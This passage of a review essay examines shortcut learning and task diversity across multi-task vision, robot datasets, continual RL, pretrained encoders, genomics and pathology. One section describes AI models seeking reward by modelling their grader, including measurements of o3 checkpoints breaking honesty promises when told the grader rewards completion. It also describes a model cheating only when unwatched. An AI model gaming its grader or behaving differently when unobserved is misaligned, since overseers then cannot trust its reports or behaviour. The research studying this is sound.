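The first term is the evidence from the animal and the second is the evidence from the background. The second term disappears only if m = 0.5. If the animal looks more like a horse, with F_a = −0.5, the first term alone gives a 27% chance of a cow. If the background is clearly a pasture (F_b = 2) and m = 0.9, the second term adds about 2.05 and the estimate rises to 74%. That estimate is correct for photographs like those in the training set. In a region where cows and pastures are unrelated, the correct estimate is still 27%, and the network will call many horses cows.

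Hu and colleagues prove that the best classifier for one task gives weight to the other task's feature whenever m differs from 0.5. Even at m = 0.5, a classifier trained on limited data will give that feature some weight by chance.

However, the calculation does not depend on joint training. A network trained on the same photographs only to recognise cows would also gain by using the background. Hu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the single-task data contain no such correlation, which can't be true if both networks see the same images. The pasture task instead makes the shortcut easier to learn, since the network now has to build the background feature anyway. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, it makes the feature more available without making it more predictive.

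Their experiments fit this reading. They used two artificial datasets in which they knew which factors caused which label, and changed the correlation between the labels after training. Multi-SEM consists of numerical variables, and Multi-MNIST of images with a digit on the left and another on the right. The spurious score is the share of a network's sensitivity that falls on factors unrelated to the task,

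ρ = Σ_(F unrelated) |∂f/∂F| / Σ_(all F) |∂f/∂F|,

with each gradient averaged over the data.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the correlation changed | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM, one task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 0.128 |
| Multi-SEM, joint | 93.6% | 88.2% | 0.246 |
| Multi-MNIST, one task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 0.261 |
| Multi-MNIST, joint | 98.7% | 84.6% | 0.328 |

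The single-task networks also used the wrong factors, but the jointly trained networks used them more. A map of the gradients for the right-hand digit showed that the jointly trained network was more sensitive to pixels on the left. Joint training lowered accuracy on the changed data by 2 to 3 points, although it slightly raised accuracy in training. This rise makes it unlikely that the tasks were competing for capacity in the network, which is the usual explanation when joint training does badly.

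Joint training does not always do this. In Caruana's road simulation, the position of the road's edge is directly relevant to how to steer, so the steering output could safely rely on it. The danger arises when labels are correlated in the training data for a reason that may not hold later.

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose replaces the shared representation with several modules Φᵢ, and lets each task t choose among them with weights A_(t,i) between 0 and 1:

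prediction for task t = f_t( Σᵢ A_(t,i) · Φᵢ(x) ).

Three penalties shape the modules and the weights. One discourages correlation between modules, so that animals and backgrounds end up in different ones. A second keeps the number of connections small while making sure every module gets some use. The third compares gradients across data from different distributions. If giving the background module more weight helps recognise cows in one set of photographs but hurts in another, the gradients for that weight differ, and training reduces the weight.

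Compared with ordinary joint training, the method improved performance by an average of 5.5% over five benchmarks, including Multi-MNIST, film ratings and street scenes. Hu and colleagues created distribution shifts by splitting the data by attributes such as a film's release date or a building's district. The average combines quite different measures of performance, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the benefit. The third penalty also needs training data in which the correlation already varies. If all the photographs came from one region, there would be no differences between gradients to penalize.

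### Pooling narrow datasets

Pooling datasets can create a correlation that none of them contains on its own, unlike in the cow example, where the correlation was already in the photographs. Xing and colleagues studied this in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes recorded independently by many groups. They focused on a selection of 27 datasets used to train several well-known robot controllers.

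In a simulator, three such controllers were given the instruction to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task found only in another dataset. Presumably the scene looked like that second dataset, and its appearance determined what the robot did. The controllers had trained on many tasks, but the appearance of a scene had usually been enough to identify the task without the instruction.

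To measure how varied each dataset is, Xing and colleagues converted the first image of every episode into a list of numbers with two pretrained image models, scaled the lists to length 1, and computed

S = 1 / E[ e^(−t·‖u − v‖²) ],

where u and v are two random images from the dataset and t = 20. By this measure, even DROID, a dataset designed to be diverse, came out several orders of magnitude below ordinary image collections. The exponential makes the difference look larger than it may be. If every pair of images were at a squared distance of 0.2, S would be about 55, and at 0.4 it would be about 3,000. The datasets were also fragmented. In a two-dimensional map of the images, the robot datasets formed separate islands, while ordinary image datasets ran into one another.

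Let u be the instruction and v the camera viewpoint. Suppose that u and v are independent within each of two equally large datasets, and that the datasets have no instructions or viewpoints in common. Anyone who knows the viewpoint then knows which dataset an episode came from, which is one bit of information, and this is also exactly what the viewpoint reveals about the instruction. Xing and colleagues divide this shared information by the average entropy of u and v. The result is

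Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the instructions and viewpoints within each dataset. With one instruction and one viewpoint per dataset, C = 0 and Ī = 1, so the viewpoint determines the instruction completely. With four equally common instructions and four viewpoints in each, C = 8 and Ī = 1/3. The viewpoint still gives away the dataset, but it only narrows eight instructions down to four, and the robot has to read the instruction to choose between those.

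The formula covers two datasets. For m datasets, each with h bits of variety in its instructions and h bits in its viewpoints, the same reasoning gives Ī = log₂m / (log₂m + h).

| Datasets pooled | Instructions (and viewpoints) in each | Ī |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 27 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 64 | 0.44 |

The shortcut is stronger in the third row than in the second, despite more than 13 times as many tasks, because the viewpoint now narrows 108 instructions down to four. More variety within each dataset weakens it again. So adding tasks without increasing the coverage within each task can strengthen the shortcut. The measure of task diversity in the theory of shared representations would not detect this, because it is computed only from the heads, under the assumption that all tasks draw on the same inputs.

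Overlap between datasets also helps, because a viewpoint that occurs in both no longer identifies either, but the datasets need similar proportions as well as shared contents. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on Ī that falls as more of the instructions and viewpoints occur in both datasets, and reaches zero when all of them do. As stated, this limit can't hold in general. Suppose both datasets contain viewpoints A and B and instructions C and D, but A and C each make up 90% of the first dataset and 10% of the second. Both datasets share every viewpoint and instruction, yet in the pooled data A occurs with C, or B with D, 82% of the time, and Ī is 0.32. Waterbirds has the same structure, with every background behind every type of bird but in very unequal numbers.

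Xing and colleagues tested the argument with a robot arm in the LIBERO simulator, using two artificial datasets. Each dataset always paired its own range of viewpoints with its own set of object positions. The researchers then tested the robot with these pairings swapped. A lack of variety within the datasets and a large difference between them both contributed to shortcut learning.

They also hypothesize that the robot will rely on the cue that differs most between datasets, because that cue has more variance and networks tend to learn high-variance features first. In Open X-Embodiment, the instructions are worded fairly similarly across datasets, while the images differ greatly. This would explain why the controllers relied on the scene instead of the instruction, and it agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found when they enlarged one feature relative to another.

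Xing and colleagues advise people who collect robot data to vary viewpoints and backgrounds within each dataset, independently of the objects and instructions, and to repeat the most important factors across datasets. If datasets must differ, they should differ more in what matters to the task than in what doesn't. When new recordings are impractical, the researchers recommend altering existing ones to add variety within datasets and reduce the differences between them. With carefully chosen alterations, a controller called π0 relied less on shortcuts and generalised better, both in simulation and on a real robot.

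### Better starts on new tasks, but less learning afterwards

Most experiments on task diversity freeze the model before testing it. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a further problem for agents that keep learning, using a grid world called Banyan. The agent walks around a map, picks up objects, and combines or transforms them to make a goal object. It sees the map and a description of the goal but has to learn the recipe. It gets a reward of +1 for making the goal object and −1 if it wastes a necessary object in the wrong combination.

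Seth and colleagues can vary each task in three ways:

- the layout of walls and objects, which changes the route
- the identity of the objects, which leaves the order of steps alone
- the structure of the recipe, which changes what has to be made first

Recipes are up to six levels deep, and every shallow recipe is part of some deeper one, so the easy tasks prepare the agent for the hard ones.

In the first experiments, an agent trained on one set of tasks and then switched to new ones. The transfer gap is its success rate at the start of the new set minus its success rate at the end of the old. The gap moved towards zero when the first set had more variety of any of the three kinds. Agents with more varied training also succeeded more often when the new tasks began. A small gap alone doesn't show good performance, since an agent that succeeds 40% of the time on both sets has no gap. Among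 agents that learned by predicting future reward, those with more varied training made smaller prediction errors at the switch, which suggests that they had a better model of what their actions were worth.

Only variety in recipe structure clearly helped the agent with its old tasks after it had trained on the new ones. Seth and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that knows the order of steps for one recipe can reuse it with other objects or on another map, but each new structure has its own order, so the agent has to learn more.

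They repeated the test in a different world, where the agent moves objects by bumping into them. With one recipe in the first set, the transfer gap was about −0.95, so the agent must have gone from almost perfect success to almost none. With 1,000 recipes, the gap was about −0.5. After training on the new tasks, success on the old ones fell by about 0.8 with one recipe and hardly at all with 1,000.

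These results show the familiar benefit of diversity, but a problem appeared when Seth and colleagues extended the sequence to ten sets of tasks. Each set had between one and 256 layouts and equally many recipe structures, giving up to 65,536 combinations. A little variety helped the agents learn each new set, but with a lot of it their success on new sets levelled off, even as they kept improving at old tasks they no longer practised. The same thing happened with other continual learning methods, different kinds of memory and larger networks, and in Kinetix, a simulated physics environment.

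The experiments establish the plateau more firmly than its cause. Ordinary forgetting can't be the cause if performance on old tasks keeps rising, and too small a network seems unlikely because larger ones behaved the same way. The agent may keep refining a general strategy that works fairly well everywhere, while the details of any one new set contribute too little to the training signal to change it. That would resemble the theories of fine-tuning in which reusing a feature already in use is easier than adding a missing one.

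The result is consistent with the finding by Raventós and colleagues that transformers need many training tasks to handle new ones. Their transformers stopped learning before the test, and in Banyan too the varied agents performed better at the start of new tasks. A test with frozen weights measures only how well an agent starts, which is separate from how far it can still improve.

### Strategies that pay in every environment

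If training on varied tasks favours whatever works for all of them, the result depends on what the tasks have in common. Ideally, they share the structure of the world. In reinforcement learning, they also all have a reward. A language model might therefore learn to predict which answers will get high scores from the grader (the program or model that scores them).

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward seeking from the better-known problem of reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend, as the Tetris player did by pausing the game. It seeks reward when it reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but holds back because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves as its designers wanted, but that might change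 as soon as it concluded that nobody was checking.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post from 2026, uses a toy model to ask when training would favour such reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about reward, and let s_R and s_L be its average reward with and without that reasoning. The simplest equation for selection, borrowed from biology, is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L).

Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as attempts that use it earn more reward than attempts that don't. In the toy model, both kinds of attempt also improve with practice and can eventually become perfect. Once they are equally good, selection between them stops. In a single environment, reward-seeking therefore wins if it starts ahead and the model is slow to learn the specific skill the environment requires, or if it starts level and improves faster. If the model learns the specific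 skill quickly, reward-seeking has little left to gain.

When a model trains in many environments, improvement in one partly carries over to the others. Suppose a fraction c carries over and the contributions add up. Practice in N environments then improves performance in each by 1 + c(N − 1) times as much as practice in that environment alone. As an illustration, knowing how to work out what a grader wants might carry over well, with c = 0.5, and knowing the tricks of one environment hardly at all, with c = 0.01. In 100 environments, the factor is 50.5 for the first skill and 1.99 for the second, so the general skill gains a relative advantage of about 25 times.

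This is why *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A model that rarely reasons about reward initially needs more training environments before reward-seeking becomes dominant. On a log-log plot of the initial rate of such reasoning against the number of environments, the boundary is roughly a straight line. The prediction still held in simulations with differing environments, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as specific skills did.

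General strategies should have an even larger advantage if the total amount of training stays fixed, because each added environment takes practice away from the others, which most hurts skills that work in only one environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

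The selection step has some experimental support. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. For example, if 20% of a model's attempts mention the grader, and one update makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely and the rest 0.95 times as likely, the share rises to 24%. In a small artificial policy, a trait that was not in the reward function became more common when it was correlated with the quality that earned reward, and less common when the correlation was negative. These changes closely followed the equation. The trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it. This supports the idea that training can spread a habit it doesn't directly reward, but the experiment did not vary the number of environments.

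The claim that variety leads to reward-seeking is less well supported. *Physics of RL* assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help a model that does think about it, which its author considers unrealistic. It also assumes no penalty for the extra reasoning. One commenter on the post points out that arithmetic also carries over between environments, as presumably do most of the abstract skills that developers want, so variety may favour all of these. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

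If reward-seeking does arise, the usual remedy of adding more varied training data may not work. Photographs of cows on beaches weaken a background shortcut because it gives the wrong answer on them. But a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores highly in every training environment, so adding environments provides no counterexamples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and offers a way to measure reward-seeking.

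Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then attempted a programming task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model weren't trying to satisfy its grader, the documents about the grader should make little difference to its behavior.

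| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 programming tests, models later in the run also tended to side more with the grader on harmless questions of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during the run, so the late model was not just more impressionable.

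These measurements show that reward-seeking grew during one run, but not that variety was the reason, because the study didn't vary it. The later versions had more training of every kind and were presumably more capable, and either could make a model better at working out what a grader rewards. In the toy model, p rises with time even in a single environment if reward-seeking earns more reward there. Isolating the effect of variety would take several runs from the same starting model, with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments along these lines with small language models. Those experiments could also measure how well each skill carries over.

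In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, but the result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

Useful habits can spread in the same way. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as honesty, improved models on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including some in areas the training had not covered. The improvements also held up when people tried to undermine them. It is hard to tell from good scores alone whether a model has become more honest or has learned that graders reward honesty. Researchers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to test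 whether these models stay honest when they believe the grader rewards something else.

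## Does large, broad pretraining remove the problem?

Many of the experiments so far used small networks, or networks pretrained only on ImageNet. Engineers now usually adapt a much larger model trained on hundreds of millions of images or a large part of the public internet. If poor transfer comes from having too few training targets, these models should transfer much better, and broad pretraining does supply many features that a narrow task would not. But the features still depend on the training objective, web data also contain spurious correlations, and later training on a narrow dataset can undo some of the benefit.

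### Labels, crops and captions

For years, most vision models started from supervised training on ImageNet. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) attributes the shift away from this to the limited size and variety of labelled datasets. Self-supervised training needs no labels. In the DINO family, a student network receives part of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network, a slowly updated copy of the student that receives a fuller view. CLIP instead learns by matching each image to its caption.

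Comparing the published models doesn't show which objective is better, because their training data differ too. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists training sets of about 142 million images for DINOv2 and 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training a CLIP and a DINO network with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, for 20 passes each. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on these two networks and on the published versions of CLIP and the original DINO.

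| Network | ImageNet | Flowers | Car models | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, same 10 million images | 65.8% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 52.3% |
| DINO, same 10 million images | 66.4% | 80.7% | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| CLIP, as published | 79.5% | 89.7% | 80.8% | 74.9% |
| DINO, as published | 76.1% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 71.0% |

With the same images, captions added 20 points on cars and 9 on birds but nothing on ImageNet or flowers. Web captions often name a car's make, so a network presumably has to tell makes apart to match images with captions, but not to match two views of the same car. Labels may not help much on cars either. Kornblith and colleagues' supervised ResNet-50 scored 60.3% on the same car dataset, about the same as the published DINO, although the two have different architectures.

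The choice of images can matter more than the objective. The published DINO, trained on ImageNet without labels or captions, scored 28 points higher on birds than a DINO trained on web images. It processed about twice as many images in total, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. A likelier reason is that ImageNet's categories include dozens of kinds of bird.

Liu and colleagues also connected each network to a language model and asked the combined model questions about pictures. When the answer depended on reading text in the picture, the version with CLIP got 47.5% right and the version with DINO got 40.0%. On chart, reasoning and general questions, the two were within 0.3 points of each other. Changing CLIP's loss, or giving it a text encoder already trained on language, did not improve the results. The captions apparently mattered more than exactly how the network learned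 from them.

DINO-style models have the advantage in dense prediction, which covers tasks that need information about every part of an image, such as which object each pixel belongs to or how far away it is. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), DINOv2 does well at these tasks without fine-tuning, while CLIP's features tend to work poorly. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) similarly found that the newer DINOv3 divided images into meaningful regions better than CLIP or SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. Even with very large training sets, each objective therefore misses information that another captures.

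### Why SigLIP 2 combines several objectives

One response is to train a single network on several objectives. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, started from SigLIP's loss, which turns matching into yes-or-no questions. Let u be the representation of an image, v that of a text, and z = +1 if they belong together and −1 if they don't. The loss for the pair is

log(1 + e^(−z(a·u·v + b))),

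where a and b are two numbers that the network also learns. Each training step uses about 32,000 images and their texts, which gives about a billion pairs.

A billion questions per step provide a lot of supervision, but nearly all are about what an image shows, and few captions describe where in the image something is. Tschannen and colleagues therefore added three other kinds of training.

| Added training | What the network has to do |
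|---|---|
| Captioning with locations | Describe the image, find the region that a phrase describes, and describe a given region |
| Self-distillation | Match a teacher's view of the whole image from a small part of it |
| Masked prediction | Match the teacher's features at positions hidden from the student |

The effect of location training is the easiest to isolate, because Tschannen and colleagues also tested models trained with only some of these objectives. They froze each model and trained a six-layer decoder on its features to find the object that a phrase described. All the models in the next table are the same size.

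| Model | Pretraining objective | Objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Captioning | 60.6% |
| CLIP | Matching images with texts | 65.2% |
| SigLIP | Matching images with texts | 67.3% |
| LocCa | Captioning with locations | 88.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | All of the above | 86.0% |

Captioning alone did no better than matching, but captioning with locations improved the result by about 20 points. This agrees with the theory of task diversity, in which a new task helps if it depends on something the existing tasks ignore. The improvement also suggests that location information was largely missing from SigLIP, or at least very hard to extract, since a six-layer decoder can recover much more than a linear probe. SigLIP 2 did slightly worse than LocCa, and Tschannen and colleagues think this may be because part of SigLIP 2's training text was not in English.

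The benefit of the other two objectives is harder to measure because SigLIP 2 differs from SigLIP in several ways at once. On a standard test of labelling every pixel, the score rose from 37.6 to 41.8, and the error in estimating depth fell from 0.576 to 0.493. Self-distillation and masked prediction should help with tasks like these. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by only 2 points for a model of similar size, from 80.5% to 82.5%, so testing only whole-image classification would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

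The objectives also interfere with each other to some extent. Self-distillation and masked prediction use altered copies of the images, and Tschannen and colleagues keep these copies out of the matching loss so that they don't weaken the link between images and text. The researchers add both objectives only in the last fifth of training, mainly to save compute, and weight them differently for each model size to balance whole-image tasks against dense ones.

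Adding objectives does not remove spurious correlations from the data. Tschannen and colleagues tested whether the models associated random objects, such as cars, with men or women. The large version of SigLIP associated them with men more than 85% of the time, compared with about 57% for SigLIP 2, where 50% would be neutral. Both models trained on 40 billion examples, so the amount of data can't explain the change. The most likely cause is a filter the researchers applied to SigLIP 2's training data to reduce associations with gender, since none of the new objectives relates to gender.

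### Several shortcuts at once

Earlier work had already shown that large models can take shortcuts from their pretraining data. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied images that offer several shortcuts. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car on a background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25%.

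The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after different kinds of training. Li and colleagues ran Group DRO and last-layer refitting with labels for either the background alone or both cues.

| Training | Usual mix | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
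| Last layer refitted, background labels | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last layer refitted, both labels | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

The ordinary network lost 11 to 15 points with one misleading cue, but 69 with two. Adding scores together can produce this pattern. If the car adds 3 to the score for the right answer and each of the two cues adds or subtracts 2, the total is 7 when both cues match, 3 when one is misleading and −1 when both are. A test that varies only one cue can therefore make a network look much more robust than it is.

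When Group DRO had labels only for the background, the network relied less on the background and more on the other object. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The results are also evidence that refitting the last layer isn't enough. Refitting did as well as Group DRO on Waterbirds, but here, with labels for both cues, it scored 31 points lower when both cues were misleading. The network may never have learned good enough features for the cars, or the rarest combinations may have had too few examples to fit the new layer well.

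Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cardboard cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the test photographs do. The watermarked photographs apparently came from the websites of carton factories. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the model became more likely to classify images as cartons.

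They then tested larger models on images with this watermark, on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, and on images with mismatched backgrounds. The table compares large vision transformers. SWAG learned from the hashtags of 3.6 billion Instagram images, and MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet images. CLIP classified the images by comparing them with the category names, without training on ImageNet labels.

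| Model | Drop with watermark | Gain on cartons with watermark | Drop on artistic versions | Drop with mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on ImageNet | 6.1 | 34 | 53.2 | 6.5 |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 4.4 | 22 | 36.5 | 3.5 |
| SWAG, linear probe | 5.7 | 6 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned | 3.2 | 20 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| CLIP | 4.5 | 12 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that large models reduce some shortcuts and amplify others. That is true of several models they tested, such as SWAG with a linear probe, which depended slightly more on the background than the supervised model did. CLIP, however, did better than the supervised model in every column, and by 47 points on artistic versions. Broad pretraining clearly helped, but all five models still lost 60 points or more when the researchers changed the texture of the photographs.

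Training without labels did not consistently reduce the accuracy lost to the watermark. MoCo v3, a self-supervised method trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the supervised networks, lost less than a supervised ResNet-50 (20.7 points compared with 26.7). With a medium-sized transformer, it lost more than its supervised counterpart (16.0 points compared with 6.7).

CLIP shows a gain on cartons even though it was never trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton photographs in LAION, a web collection that researchers have used to train versions of CLIP. A larger sample from the same source can reproduce a spurious correlation instead of diluting it.

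Fine-tuning can also strengthen a shortcut that was weak after pretraining. Fine-tuning SWAG on ImageNet reduced the drops from watermarks and backgrounds but increased the gain on cartons from 6 points to 20. This is a difference of only seven images, since ImageNet has 50 test images of cartons, but the gain also rose in the two other sizes of SWAG that Li and colleagues tested, from 18 to 24 points and from 8 to 18.

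All these models are several years old, and newer encoders may do better. The 2026 finding that DINOv2 and SigLIP did not seem to rely on the backgrounds in Waterbirds suggests that they do. But Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, and the UrbanCars results show that a model's performance on images with one shortcut can be a poor guide to its performance on images with two.

### Pretrained models of the genome

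Broad pretraining has a weaker record in genomics, where researchers pretrain models on long DNA sequences and then adapt them to tasks such as recognising the regions that control genes. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared such models, including the Nucleotide Transformer (NT), with supervised networks trained only on each task, which they produced with a workflow called DASHA. Yang and colleagues cite the results as evidence that pretraining misses features.

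| Model | Parameters | DNA letters in pretraining | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASHA | 10.5M | None | 0.761 | 3.69 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9M | 35 billion | 0.725 | 4.69 |
| NT, many species | 500M | 174 billion | 0.700 | 3.81 |
| NT, many species | 2.5B | 174 billion | 0.697 | 4.08 |
| Wide ResNet | 2.0M | None | 0.694 | 6.83 |
| NT, human genomes | 2.5B | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 | 7.00 |
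| NT, human genomes | 500M | 20.5 trillion | 0.625 | 10.52 |

DASHA has the best average score without any pretraining. Its lead in average rank is tiny, however, so it must have done much better than the Nucleotide Transformers on some tasks and worse on others. The Wide ResNet, an ordinary supervised network, came behind several pretrained models, so DASHA's success probably owes a lot to how well its workflow fits each network to its task. DASHA's result is a good reason to doubt the value of these pretrained models, but it is only indirect evidence that they lost features in the way the mixture counterexample of Yang and colleagues would predict.

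The comparison among the Nucleotide Transformers is better evidence about breadth. The versions trained on many species scored higher than those trained on human genomes, even though the human data contained over 100 times as much DNA. Any two human genomes are almost identical, so the 20.5 trillion letters in the human data contain a lot of repetition. Making the model five times larger raised the score by 0.031 with human genomes and not at all with many species. Switching the smaller model from human genomes to many species raised its score by 0.075.

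### Cancer biomarkers that occur together

In cancer medicine, a shortcut can come from biology rather than from how the data were collected. Pathologists test tumours for biomarkers, molecular properties that help doctors choose a treatment. Researchers have trained networks to predict these from microscope images of tissue, which would be faster and cheaper than a genetic test. But many biomarkers tend to occur together. For example, in colorectal cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair.

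Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that BRAF is mutated in half of those and in 5% of the rest. A model that detects MSI perfectly but uses no other information about BRAF will look like a good test for BRAF mutations. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. This model's AUROC for BRAF is 0.80 across all 1,000 tumours, but only 0.5, which is chance level, when tumours with MSI and tumours without it are tested separately.

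Dawood and colleagues looked for this pattern in a study published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. It covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Many models were accurate overall but much less accurate within groups of patients who had similar results for a related biomarker, similar tumour grades (how abnormal the cells look) or similar total numbers of mutations. For example, models for MSI in colorectal cancer did worse when the researchers grouped patients by linked molecular features.

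The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) compares the models with predictions based on tumour grade alone. For some biomarkers, the models were right just over 80% of the time, and the grade-based predictions about 75%. Most of the models' apparent skill may therefore come from features that pathologists already record.

Relying on MSI to predict BRAF is statistically sound as long as the two are linked in the same way in new patients, but it can still mislead doctors because the two biomarkers call for different treatments. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' warning that a model that can't distinguish the two lacks clinical utility, however high its AUROC.

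MSI may also be easier to detect than BRAF. *Dictionary-based Pathology Mining with Hard-instance-assisted Classifier Debiasing for Genetic Biomarker Prediction* (2026) reports that a standard method using features from CTransPath, a network pretrained on tissue images, had an AUROC of 0.88 for MSI but 0.68 for BRAF on one set of colorectal tumours, although the margins of error were wide. If pretrained features make MSI more available than BRAF, a classifier fitted to BRAF labels will tend to use MSI, much as Hermann and colleagues found with artificial features.

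*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies up to March 2026, concludes that routine tissue images do contain molecular information. But it is unclear which biomarker a model has detected, and data from more patients would not resolve this if their biomarkers were correlated in the same way.

### Pretraining that reduced a shortcut

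In other cases, pretraining can prevent a shortcut. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained a network to diagnose heart failure from X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. They chose training data in which every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every other patient was younger. In the test data, age and heart failure were unrelated.

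Networks can easily pick up this sort of cue. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks that could recognise a patient's sex almost perfectly from a single X-ray and, in two large public collections, tell older patients from younger ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90. When the researchers fine-tuned all of an ImageNet-pretrained network on the skewed data, its AUROC for heart failure was only 0.66.

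They then tried a different sequence, pretraining the network on the two public X-ray collections, training it to recognise pneumonia in patients whose age was unrelated to that diagnosis, freezing its features, and fitting only the last layer to the skewed heart-failure data. The AUROC rose to 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, so both figures are uncertain, but the same sequence also helped when the shortcut was sex or body mass index.

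This reverses the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, who learned features from skewed data and fitted the last layer to balanced data. Here the features were learned from balanced data, and the last layer was fitted to data in which age predicted the answer perfectly. The last layer could have used age if age had been easy to extract from the frozen features. Pneumonia and heart failure both change how the lungs look, so the features were relevant to the new task, but they did not strongly encode age.

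Further experiments support this explanation. Results generally got worse as Jabbour and colleagues let the skewed data change more of the network's layers. Training on pneumonia and heart failure together was also worse for most of the shortcuts, presumably because the heart-failure task could still shape the shared features.

The method depends on the earlier task being free of the shortcut. To test this, Jabbour and colleagues created an artificial shortcut by blurring some X-rays slightly more than others, and varied how closely the blur matched the pneumonia labels. The method still helped when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong and the blur was easy or moderately easy to detect, accuracy fell almost to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all of the 14 labels in the two public collections were also correlated with age, though none strongly, and pretraining on those labels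 alone helped less than pretraining on them with the pneumonia task added.

### Tuning a broad model on narrow data

Marty and colleagues' compression account gives a rough way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. In the earlier example, the harder rule took 3,000 more bits to describe and saved 0.1 bits per example, so the switch to it came at 30,000 examples.

Pretraining changes the first of these numbers, the extra length of the intended rule. If a model already has a good feature for bird species, a rule that uses it is short. If the extra length falls to 300 bits, the switch comes at 3,000 examples. But the saving per example depends only on the new data. If the background always matches the bird there, the saving is zero, and the intended rule is favored only if pretraining has made it the shorter one. Pretraining can also shorten the wrong rule, as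 it may have done with MSI.

Language models face the same problem after pretraining, when developers train them further on much smaller datasets to follow instructions or do a particular job. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, put spurious correlations into such datasets for mathematics, following constrained instructions and answering questions about documents. They compared a version of each dataset with 10% spurious correlation to one with 90%, using three methods:

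- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers
- DPO, in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer
- KTO, in which it learns from single answers marked as good or bad

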